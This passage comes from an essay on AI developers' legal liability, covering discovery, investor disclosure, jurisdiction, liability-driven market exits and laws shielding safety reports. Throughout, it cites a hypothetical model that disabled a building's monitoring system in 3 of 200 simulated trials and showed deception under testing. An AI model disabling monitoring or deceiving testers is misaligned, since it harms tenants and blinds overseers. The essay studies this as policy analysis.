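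In the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chats that it normally erases within 30 days after users delete them, since they might show ChatGPT reproducing newspaper articles. OpenAI had to keep doing so until late September. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a separate order to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised chats. These chats would be very useful to anyone studying how chatbots affect people, but the plaintiffs may use them only for the lawsuit. OpenAI publicly opposed both orders on privacy grounds, a reason for deleting chats that is unrelated to hiding evidence.

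### What a company must tell its investors

Fear of shareholder lawsuits, by contrast, pushes companies to disclose more. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and main risks. If the statement leaves out an important fact that it should have included, people who bought the shares and lost money can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Suppose a company sells $50 billion of shares, and they lose half their value when a danger it concealed comes to light. The buyers could claim up to $25 billion.

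This pressure led Anthropic to warn about the limits of insurance in its filing of 10 November 2026. The warning protects Anthropic if a shareholder later claims that nobody mentioned the risk. It also gave the nonprofits a quotation for the suit they filed two days later. The company's lawyers must have known that something like this could happen, and evidently thought that leaving the warning out was riskier.

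A vague warning to investors isn't always enough either. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. A memo from its legal and policy staff warned that disclosure would attract regulators, and Google kept the fault secret until the *Wall Street Journal* reported it that October. Shareholders sued Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case continue, partly because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could mislead investors by warning that its models might break into other people's systems when they already have.

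Investors are entitled to know about risks to their money, which are not always the same as risks to the public. If a developer expects to pay for only a small share of the harm its model might do, much of that harm may never affect its share price enough to appear in a filing.

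## Whether developers move abroad

Moving abroad gives AI developers limited protection from lawsuits, because an injured person can usually sue a company where its product did the harm. Opponents of AI liability often overlook this when they warn that developers will leave if lawsuits become too expensive. Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, has its headquarters in London, but an American family that blamed Gemini for a man's suicide sued in an American court. If the developer in the imagined case had trained its model in London and sold it to the same landlord, the tenant could bring much the same suit.

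People also use "moving abroad" for several different events. A developer can shift its research to another country or keep a product out of a place where it expects trouble. Its customers can also switch to a foreign supplier that is harder to sue, and then the developer loses business without moving.

### Which court, and whose law

To hear a suit, a court needs jurisdiction, or authority over the defendant. In the United States, a company can always be sued in the states where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Other states' courts have jurisdiction if the company deliberately did business there and the injury is related to that business. Ford argued that courts in Montana and Minnesota couldn't hear suits over crashes on their roads, because it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 2021.

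Companies that sell through distributors can more easily avoid lawsuits. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), an English metal-cutting machine badly injured a worker's hand in New Jersey. The manufacturer sold its machines through an American distributor, and no more than four had reached the state. The Supreme Court held that the worker couldn't sue the manufacturer in New Jersey.

The court must then decide whose law applies. Most American states use the law of the place with the closest connection to the dispute, which for a physical injury is usually where it happened. Ohio's negligence rules would therefore apply to a tenant hurt in Ohio, whether the developer was in San Francisco or Singapore. For punitive damages, judges sometimes instead apply the law of the place where the company made the bad decision.

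A developer can choose the court and the law by contract, which is cheaper than moving abroad. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, send most disputes with American users to private arbitration. But such terms may not bind people who never agreed to them, like the tenant.

### Collecting the money

A judgment is of little use to a plaintiff if the company won't pay it. American states must enforce each other's judgments, so moving from California to Texas wouldn't protect a developer's assets. Foreign courts are freer to refuse, because the United States has no treaty in force that obliges other countries to enforce its civil judgments. In 1992 Germany's highest civil court enforced the compensatory part of a Californian award but not the punitive part. A developer with all its money in Germany could therefore avoid paying punitive damages, which depend more than other damages on what the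 developer knew.

Few large companies could keep all their money out of reach, since a plaintiff can seize American bank accounts, buildings and payments that American customers owe. Courts can still put pressure on a defendant with few such assets, as the litigation over Chinese drywall shows. Thousands of American homeowners found that drywall from Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer, gave off gases that corroded their wiring. Taishan at first ignored their suits. In 2014 a federal judge in New Orleans held it in contempt and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part. The company returned to court the following year, at least partly because the order threatened its access to American buyers. In 2019, about ten years after the first suits, it agreed to pay $248 million.

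Moving can also make discovery harder. American judges can demand documents held abroad, but a plaintiff may have to litigate for years to get them. China's Data Security Law, in force since 2021, forbids companies to give foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. A developer that kept its safety tests there could tell an American judge that Chinese law prevented it from handing them over. The judge could still punish it for not producing them, so this works best for a company with little to lose in America.

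Leaving a market altogether is the only kind of departure that prevents future injuries there, and so future lawsuits. Contraceptives are the standard example.

### Contraceptives

In the 1970s and 1980s, women sued A.H. Robins over the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine device (IUD) that caused serious infections. The company went bankrupt in 1985. Lawyers then turned to other IUDs, including G.D. Searle's Copper-7. According to Viscusi, Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending four suits over a product with annual sales of $11 million. Searle won all four, Time's *Birth Control* reports, but still stopped selling the device in the United States in January 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *Searle Taking 2 IUDs Off U.S. Market* adds that the company couldn't get adequate insurance.

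Legal fees for four suits, at 14% of sales, were alarming mainly because hundreds more suits could follow. Segal (1997), who led the development of the contraceptive implant Norplant, wrote that no scientific evidence supported the claims against copper IUDs. But in 1988 a Minnesota jury awarded $8.75 million, mostly in punitive damages, to a woman who blamed her infertility on the Copper-7. Searle had left the market by then but was still liable for the devices it had already sold.

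In 1990 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the United States had fallen about a decade behind Europe in developing contraceptives, partly because of liability costs. One important product, a hormonal IUD, was on sale in Finland in 1990 but did not reach American women until the end of 2000. Multinational Monitor (1991) reported that at least nine large American drug companies were developing new contraceptives between the early 1960s and the mid-1980s, and only one afterwards.

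Lawsuits were not the only cause. The committee's report, *Developing New Contraceptives* (Mastroianni, Donaldson and Kane, 1990), describes how the FDA made companies start toxicity studies of hormonal contraceptives that lasted up to seven years in dogs and ten in monkeys, and relaxed these rules only in 1987. Critics said the agency's rules for human trials drove research abroad, but the committee noted that nobody knew how much, and that the United States was still the most profitable market for most drugs. Companies also wanted to avoid controversy, according to *Liability concerns in contraceptive research and development* (1999).

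The American companies mostly gave up contraceptive research instead of moving it abroad. European companies continued theirs and could still sell in the United States when they thought it worthwhile. Foreign implant makers likewise kept inventing after DuPont withdrew. The IUD returned in 1988, when a small company began selling a copper model that the large ones had declined to sell.

Wyeth later withheld a product from the United States because of the risk of lawsuits there. After hundreds of suits over Norplant, it was deciding whether to launch a successor that the FDA had approved in 1996. Its spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (1998) that the company was assessing the American market, "including litigation". Wyeth never launched the product there, though women in other countries could get it.

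### AI products withheld from one place

AI companies have withheld products from Europe much more often than they have moved anything. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the European Union and 7% in the United Kingdom, compared with the United States. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share, about 26% of its models in the EU.

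GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, judged from public sources that regulation was the main cause of 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases, and that nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Data protection law mattered most, especially its limits on training with personal data. The UK has similar law but enforced it less aggressively and clarified it sooner, which probably explains its lower figure. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

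The delays were usually short and became rarer. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, when it was the most capable model available, but European developers could build on it from the first day. GovAI found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld in the first five months of 2026.

Companies have an interest in blaming regulators, so their explanations may be biased. Apple announced in June 2026 that its new Siri would not come to European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act, which makes large platforms open their systems to competitors. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that regulators had accepted none of its proposed solutions. A Commission spokesman replied that nothing in the law prohibited the launch and that the decision was Apple's alone, according to WOKV (2026). Both could be right, since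 the law may allow the product only on terms that Apple dislikes. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that many European policymakers suspected American companies of delaying products to make a political point.

None of these explanations concerns people injured by AI. The EU's new product liability rules take effect only in December 2026, so the delays are evidence about regulators, not injury suits.

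Illinois offers better evidence about the effect of lawsuits. A 2008 state law lets people sue companies that collect scans of their faces without written consent, for $1,000 to $5,000 a violation, without having to prove any loss. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In May 2022 Meta switched off some face filters in Illinois and Texas, saying it wanted to avoid meritless litigation. Texas has a similar law, but only the state can enforce it. Sony doesn't sell Aibo, its face-recognising robot dog, in Illinois.

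Companies were willing to withhold these products because Illinois has only about 4% of the US population and a face filter earns little. The same calculation explains why Searle could drop an $11 million device. A frontier developer could reasonably switch off a risky feature in one state, but withholding its main model from the whole country would cost far more than any judgment so far.

### The threat to leave California

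California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. He pointed out that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its offices to Texas.

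Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so it is unknown whether any developer would have left. OpenAI's later actions suggest that it would have stayed. The company remained in California after Newsom signed the weaker law on safety frameworks in 2025. In its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI had argued for consistent national rules partly because California is home to so many leading AI companies. In October 2025, after negotiating with the state's attorney general over OpenAI's restructuring, Altman wrote that he had made clear the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

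After a Delaware judge struck down his Tesla pay package in January 2024, Elon Musk moved the legal homes of Tesla and SpaceX from Delaware to Texas. This changed the law governing their shareholder disputes, which normally follow the law of the state of incorporation. It gives Musk no protection against lawsuits from people injured by a chatbot, who can sue where they live.

A threat to move research out of the country is only slightly more credible. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked. Developers do build data centres abroad, for cheap electricity and foreign investment, and they hire researchers in London and Zurich. These projects make it easier to move some work, but a company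 remains within reach of American plaintiffs while it has American customers. Alphabet, for example, earns about half its revenue in the United States.

Moving abroad doesn't end the American government's influence either. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, and suggests that national security may now limit European access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

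The more serious risk is that new companies choose to start elsewhere, which is hard to measure because no existing company leaves. But a company based abroad would face the same suits if it sold to Americans, and staying out of the American market would mean giving up the largest source of revenue to avoid a cost that, so far, has been small.

### Models whose makers are hard to sue

Customers can turn to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them, so anyone can download a model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek has licensed its best-known model under terms that disclaim all liability, and it earns little in the United States that a court could seize. If it only posted a file on a public website, a court might also find that it had never deliberately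 done business in the tenant's state. Alibaba is easier for a court to reach because its shares trade in New York and it has American data centres.

The landlord who installs the model can still be sued, and so can any American company that adapts or hosts it. Whether the landlord switches models therefore depends on how much of the harm the landlord expects to pay for. In the earlier example, the developer earned $300 a year from each building and expected $500 in liability. Suppose it now charges $800 and pays for any accident itself. A Chinese model costs $100 a year to run but causes twice as many accidents, so its expected harm is $1,000. A landlord who expects to pay for all of that harm stays with the American model, because $1,100 is more than $800. One who expects to pay for less than 70% of it switches, which doubles the risk to the tenants.

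Companies have ample reason to switch to Chinese models regardless of lawsuits. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he described as good, fast and cheap. There is no good evidence yet that anyone has chosen a Chinese model because its maker is hard to sue. American developers' liability costs have been too small to have raised prices much.

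Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a remedy in September 2025, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025). If the developer is beyond the court's jurisdiction, insolvent or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the victim could hold the "deployer", whoever uses the model, liable to the same extent as the developer. If the developer is before the court and able to pay, the court would have to dismiss the claim against a deployer that neither modified nor misused the model. Several states already treat shops this way when a product's foreign manufacturer can't be sued. In the example, the landlord would expect to pay for nearly all the harm, so the American model would become the cheaper choice.

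The bill would also give victims a claim under federal law. When no single state has jurisdiction over a foreign defendant, federal courts hearing such a claim can consider the defendant's dealings with the whole country, which would help the victims of a company like McIntyre.

Another part of the bill would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and would ban those that don't from deploying their products there. This would be useful against a company with American customers, but it would do little about a company that gives its model away and nothing about copies Americans have already downloaded. The bill had not moved past the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to BillTrack50, though a broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office repeats both rules.

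Making the landlord responsible also has drawbacks. A landlord can't judge how carefully engineers in Hangzhou tested a model, and may have neither enough money to pay damages nor an insurer that still covers AI. The tenant would also have no internal documents from the developer to use as evidence. But the tenant's lawyers could download the model itself, which they can rarely get from an American developer before discovery. An expert could run the 200 simulated trials and count how often the model disabled a monitoring system. The results would help prove a defect but couldn't prove that the maker had known about it, so the tenant still couldn't win punitive damages.

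## Rules that try to separate candour from liability

Developers have legal reasons not to disclose a bad test result, such as the imagined developer's 3 failures in 200 simulated trials. Legislators have tried to change this by keeping some safety records out of court, penalising companies that withhold evidence, requiring publication, and offering protection from lawsuits in return for openness. The test for each rule is whether it would make that developer better off disclosing the result.

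### Keeping safety records out of court

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff can't prove carelessness, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a safety improvement that the defendant made after the injury. If the imagined developer blocked its model's access to alarms the week after the tenant's injury, a federal jury would normally not hear about the change. The jury might hear about it if the developer claimed that no such fix was possible.

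The rule against using later repairs as proof of fault encourages companies to fix a danger more than to talk about it. Most federal courts apply it to the change itself but not to the investigation that led to it, so a developer's written reasons for altering a model could still be used against it. California's version doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, and many of the chatbot suits are in California courts. There is little direct evidence that the rule leads to more repairs. Medical device makers held back new designs while they fought federal lawsuits, so the rule evidently didn't remove their fear that a redesign would hurt them in court.

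Companies have also asked for a privilege covering their internal safety reviews. A federal judge in Washington recognized such a privilege in 1970 for the minutes of hospital staff meetings, but most courts have since refused to extend it. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California held that no such privilege protected a cruise company's routine safety reviews. The court said companies already have good reasons to carry out these reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits.

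In 1996 Congress created a privilege for lenders that test themselves for discrimination. A bank can, for instance, send in pretend borrowers of different races and keep the results from regulators and plaintiffs. It loses the protection if it fails to correct a likely violation, publishes the results or cites them in its own defence. The correction requirement is sensible, but because publishing forfeits the privilege, the law encourages banks to test and fix their lending while keeping the results private.

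Beginning with Oregon in 1993, about half the states have passed similar laws on pollution, which let companies keep environmental audits private, escape penalties for violations they report and correct, or both. A 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these laws led companies to audit more. The Environmental Protection Agency opposes audit privileges and instead reduces fines for companies that find, report and promptly correct their own violations. A 2008 study of that policy by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity for doing so, and also if regulators had recently inspected or punished them.

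Aviation has the most admired reporting system. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and shared them with the names removed. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year, so its users evidently believe they are better off reporting.

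That protection is mainly against the regulator. Courts have disagreed about whether an airline must give crash victims the reports its crews filed under similar company programmes. Accident investigations have firmer protection. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a suit for damages, though they can still use its investigators' factual findings and gather their own evidence. The risk of dying on an American airliner fell by about 83% in the decade to 2008, but better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed, and nobody knows how much came from confidential reporting.

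### What hospitals did

Hospitals provide better evidence on whether legal protection makes people speak up. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analyses of mistakes to a specialised patient safety organisation, and plaintiffs can't obtain them in discovery. Patients can still get their own medical records. A 2019 survey by the health department's inspector general found that more than half of general hospitals worked with such an organisation. Four in five of those said its feedback had helped prevent harm, though they were rating a programme they had chosen to join.

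The Act followed a widespread belief that doctors hide mistakes because they fear lawsuits. Schwartz (2013), in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, questioned how far that is true. Doctors do fail to report many errors, but doctors in rarely sued specialties report no more than others. Doctors in New Zealand, where injured patients receive compensation without proving fault, underreport almost as much as American doctors. A 2003 survey of the fifty states found little difference in reporting between states that kept error reports confidential and states that didn't. Embarrassment and professional loyalty may discourage reporting more than fear of lawsuits does.

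Schwartz also interviewed 35 people, nearly all of them hospital staff responsible for legal risk or patient safety, and surveyed 413 more. In states that kept apologies out of court, 84% of hospitals had a policy of apologising to patients after careless treatment, compared with 80% in states without that protection, a difference small enough to be chance. Several managers said that the facts would come out in discovery anyway, so it was better for the patient to hear them from the hospital. The hospitals' accreditation body had also required them to disclose bad outcomes since 2001.

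Openness may have saved money at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s. New claims fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006, and the average cost of a lawsuit fell from about $406,000 to $228,000. Malpractice claims seem to have been falling elsewhere too, so the policy may not explain the whole drop.

Legal protection mattered more for discussions among staff. The risk manager at a small South Carolina hospital thought formal reviews of nurses' mistakes could be very useful, but the hospital held none because state law protected only reviews by physicians. At another hospital, managers used to change a procedure after a lawsuit without telling staff why. Once the hospital had the protection of the 2005 Act, they could discuss the problem while the case was still open.

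Only about 8% of the people invited to take the survey answered, and they were administrators describing their own hospitals. Still, the study suggests that requirements and self-interest can make an organisation tell people when it has hurt them, while a privilege helps its staff investigate. An AI developer would probably save less by being open than Michigan did, because a hospital tells one patient who already knows that something went wrong, whereas a developer that publishes a failure rate tells every possible plaintiff.

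### Presuming the worst about a company that withholds evidence

The European Union has made secrecy riskier for defendants once a case begins. Its product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must require the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If there is a defect and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

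Disclosure may not help the claimant enough, because a judge may be unable to understand a model's test logs. The court must therefore presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. According to the directive's recitals (introductory explanations), published by the Council of the European Union, a person suing over an AI system need not explain how it works. The company may have to compile new documents from the data it holds, though courts must protect trade secrets and legal privilege. These disclosure duties are a large change for most continental European courts, which have nothing like American discovery.

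The directive counts software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and the European Union treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover services, however, and it can be harder to decide whether a company is supplying software or only using it to provide a service. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is using the software. By that test, a companion chatbot is clearly a product, because the consumer decides when to use it and what to type. A hospital that uses AI to read a patient's scan is providing a service, but the AI is a product if the patient sues its developer. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the distinction.

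The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover milder distress or purely financial losses. The European Law Institute warns that causation may also be hard to prove when a chatbot's words prompted a person to act. The tenant's brain damage would be a covered type of harm and wouldn't raise that difficulty with causation.

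Not knowing about a defect is a weaker defence under the directive than in an American negligence case. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may abolish this defence for some products. It can't rely on its own failure to look. A long list of possible side effects doesn't excuse an unsafe product either. The directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages, so proof that the developer knew about the 3 failures would matter less than in America.

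A developer with moderately bad evidence is therefore better off disclosing it when a court asks, but one with very bad evidence might still gain by hiding it. Suppose a company expects to lose 95% of the time if the judge reads its report and 70% of the time if it withholds the report and tries to rebut the presumption. It does better to withhold, unless national law adds a further penalty, which the directive leaves to each country. The court also has to realise that the evidence exists. A developer that never ran the 200 trials has nothing to hand over, although the claimant could still rely on the presumption for complex cases. These rules give a company little reason to publish before anyone sues.

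The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have extended disclosure and proof rules to fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025. Incidents involving AI agents have revived the idea, because some of the harm occurred in testing, before a product was on sale. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with one supporter of new legislation, the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist parties supporting Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about such legislation.

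### Requiring developers to publish

California and New York have gone further by requiring frontier AI developers to publish safety information before anything goes wrong. California's SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessments of those risks and describe the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. The law prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

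New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. As a bill, it included fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Frontiers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
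|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who can seek the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general |

Plaintiffs can quote anything a company publishes under these laws. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, so a journalist can't get them from the state, but SB 53 doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in discovery. European law gives more protection to companies that report problems. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that hackers are exploiting a flaw, and send a full notification within 72 hours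 (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). The same regulation provides that the mere act of notifying doesn't increase a company's liability, though the company can still be sued over the flaw itself.

The developer in the imagined case could probably have kept its two-page report private under SB 53. A model that switches off a monitoring system in a simulated building may not be a catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't require a company to report deceptive behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it. After the tenant's injury the developer might have to report, because reportable incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes bodily injury. It would then be better off reporting, because although the fine for not doing so is much smaller than the likely damages, the tenant's lawyers could use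 a proven failure to report as evidence of concealment.

Neither law prescribes which tests a developer must run, so a company can still avoid a bad result by choosing easy ones. Registers of drug trials work better partly because a regulator decides which trials a drug needs. But publication does show which tests a company chose. If several developers report how often their models disable monitoring systems and one does not, plaintiffs, insurers and journalists will ask why. It's too early to say whether SB 53 has made any model safer.

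### Protection from suits in return for openness

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill proposed in June 2025, comes closest to rewarding a developer for reporting a bad result. It would protect AI developers from lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product for a client and the client is harmed. To qualify, a developer would have to publish how it designed and tested the model and describe the model's known failures. The developer would also have to disclose any newly discovered failure within 30 days or risk losing the protection. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

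Under the bill, which Congress has not passed, a covered developer would be much better off disclosing a failure. But the client could then recover damages only from the doctor or lawyer, who may have read about the failure in a long document and can do little to fix the model. The bill wouldn't help the developer in the tenant's case, because a landlord is not a licensed professional acting for a client.

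California's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have given developers a defence against injury claims if they met standards set by approved private organisations. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar plan, in which private bodies authorised and overseen by the government would check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would be protected from tort claims over what users do with their models. Ball wants several such bodies, so that they can try different methods and compete.

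Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers. The landlord who asked for a lower heating bill wasn't misusing anything, so the tenant could still sue the developer. Whether the plan would encourage candour depends on how the private body treats bad news. The developer has good reason to report the 3 failures if the body responds by requiring a fix, but a new reason to stay silent if it responds by withdrawing certification. Developers would also prefer lenient certifiers, which is why Ball includes government oversight. AI Frontiers warns that rules of this sort can become "accountability theatre", in which companies produce paperwork instead of safer models.

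Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that careful developers already gain from documenting their safety work, because following a voluntary standard helps to show reasonable care. Following an industry's custom may not be enough, though. In 1932, for example, a court blamed a tugboat's owners for cargo lost in a storm because the boat had no working radio, even though most tugs had none. The argument is sound for a developer with a good record, but it doesn't help one that found a danger and released the model anyway.

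They also suggest a liability cap for developers that agree to rigorous safety standards, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. But a nuclear plant can't operate without a federal licence and inspections, whether or not its liability is capped, so the Act is poor evidence that a cap would persuade companies to accept standards voluntarily.

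### Bills to override state law

Congress could also change these incentives by preempting state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI regulations, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 the European Law Institute listed two undecided federal proposals on AI liability, the AI LEAD Act and a broader draft known as the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act.

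The effect on candour depends on which state laws Congress overrides. The ban proposed in 2025 exempted laws that apply to everyone, which probably included ordinary negligence law. A similar ban today could end the duty to publish under SB 53 while leaving companies exposed to suits over what they publish, the worst combination for disclosure. A law that also removed injury claims would make disclosure much less risky, but it would take away much of companies' incentive to look for safety problems. Medical device makers that gained such protection in 2008 still had to pass the FDA's strictest review, which has no equivalent for AI.

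Some state proposals would make a company's knowledge matter less in court. AI Frontiers describes a 2025 Rhode Island bill that would make developers liable when a model injures someone other than its user through conduct that would be negligent or intentional if a human did it. This rule is close to Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, and it would give the developer less to lose by writing the two-page report.

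### Protecting the report without protecting the conduct

The main objection to all these shields is that the threat of lawsuits produced some of the safety spending. When American states capped damages for injured patients, medical instrument patenting fell. Lawsuits also supply information that staff don't report. Over 95% of the hospitals in Schwartz's survey used material from lawsuits in their safety work. Anaesthetists faced unusually many claims, and in 1983 they began studying closed malpractice files, which would not have existed without the lawsuits. About ten years later their error rate had fallen from one in every 10,000–20,000 operations to one in 200,000. Better monitoring equipment accounts for part of the drop.

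Supporters of reporting privileges reply that a law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. The accident investigation rule in aviation already keeps the official report out of court but leaves the airline liable for the crash. If a similar rule covered safety findings that AI developers sent to a regulator, the tenant's lawyers couldn't show the jury the two-page report, but they could demand the model and its logs, hire an expert to repeat the 200 trials, and prove that the model was dangerous.

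Plaintiffs would lose the easiest proof that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps punitive damages with it. That loss matters when a company found the danger and released the model anyway. Legislators could limit it by borrowing the lending law's condition and protecting a finding only if the developer reported it promptly and dealt with the danger. The protection would cover a developer that blocked access to alarms and told its customers why, but not one that added a line of instructions and said nothing.

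Such a rule would have to define the protected document narrowly. After data breaches, companies claimed legal privilege over ordinary technical work, and a broad privilege for "safety research" would encourage developers to label everything that way. Protecting only one report, sent to one agency by a fixed deadline, would leave emails, test logs and meeting notes open to discovery.

Even a well-drafted privilege wouldn't make a dangerous model cheaper to repair. The company in the earlier example refused a free test mainly because a bad result would have committed it to a $300 million fix. A privilege that depends on making the fix wouldn't change that, so a developer in the same position would still prefer not to run the 200 trials unless the law required them or made skipping them just as expensive.
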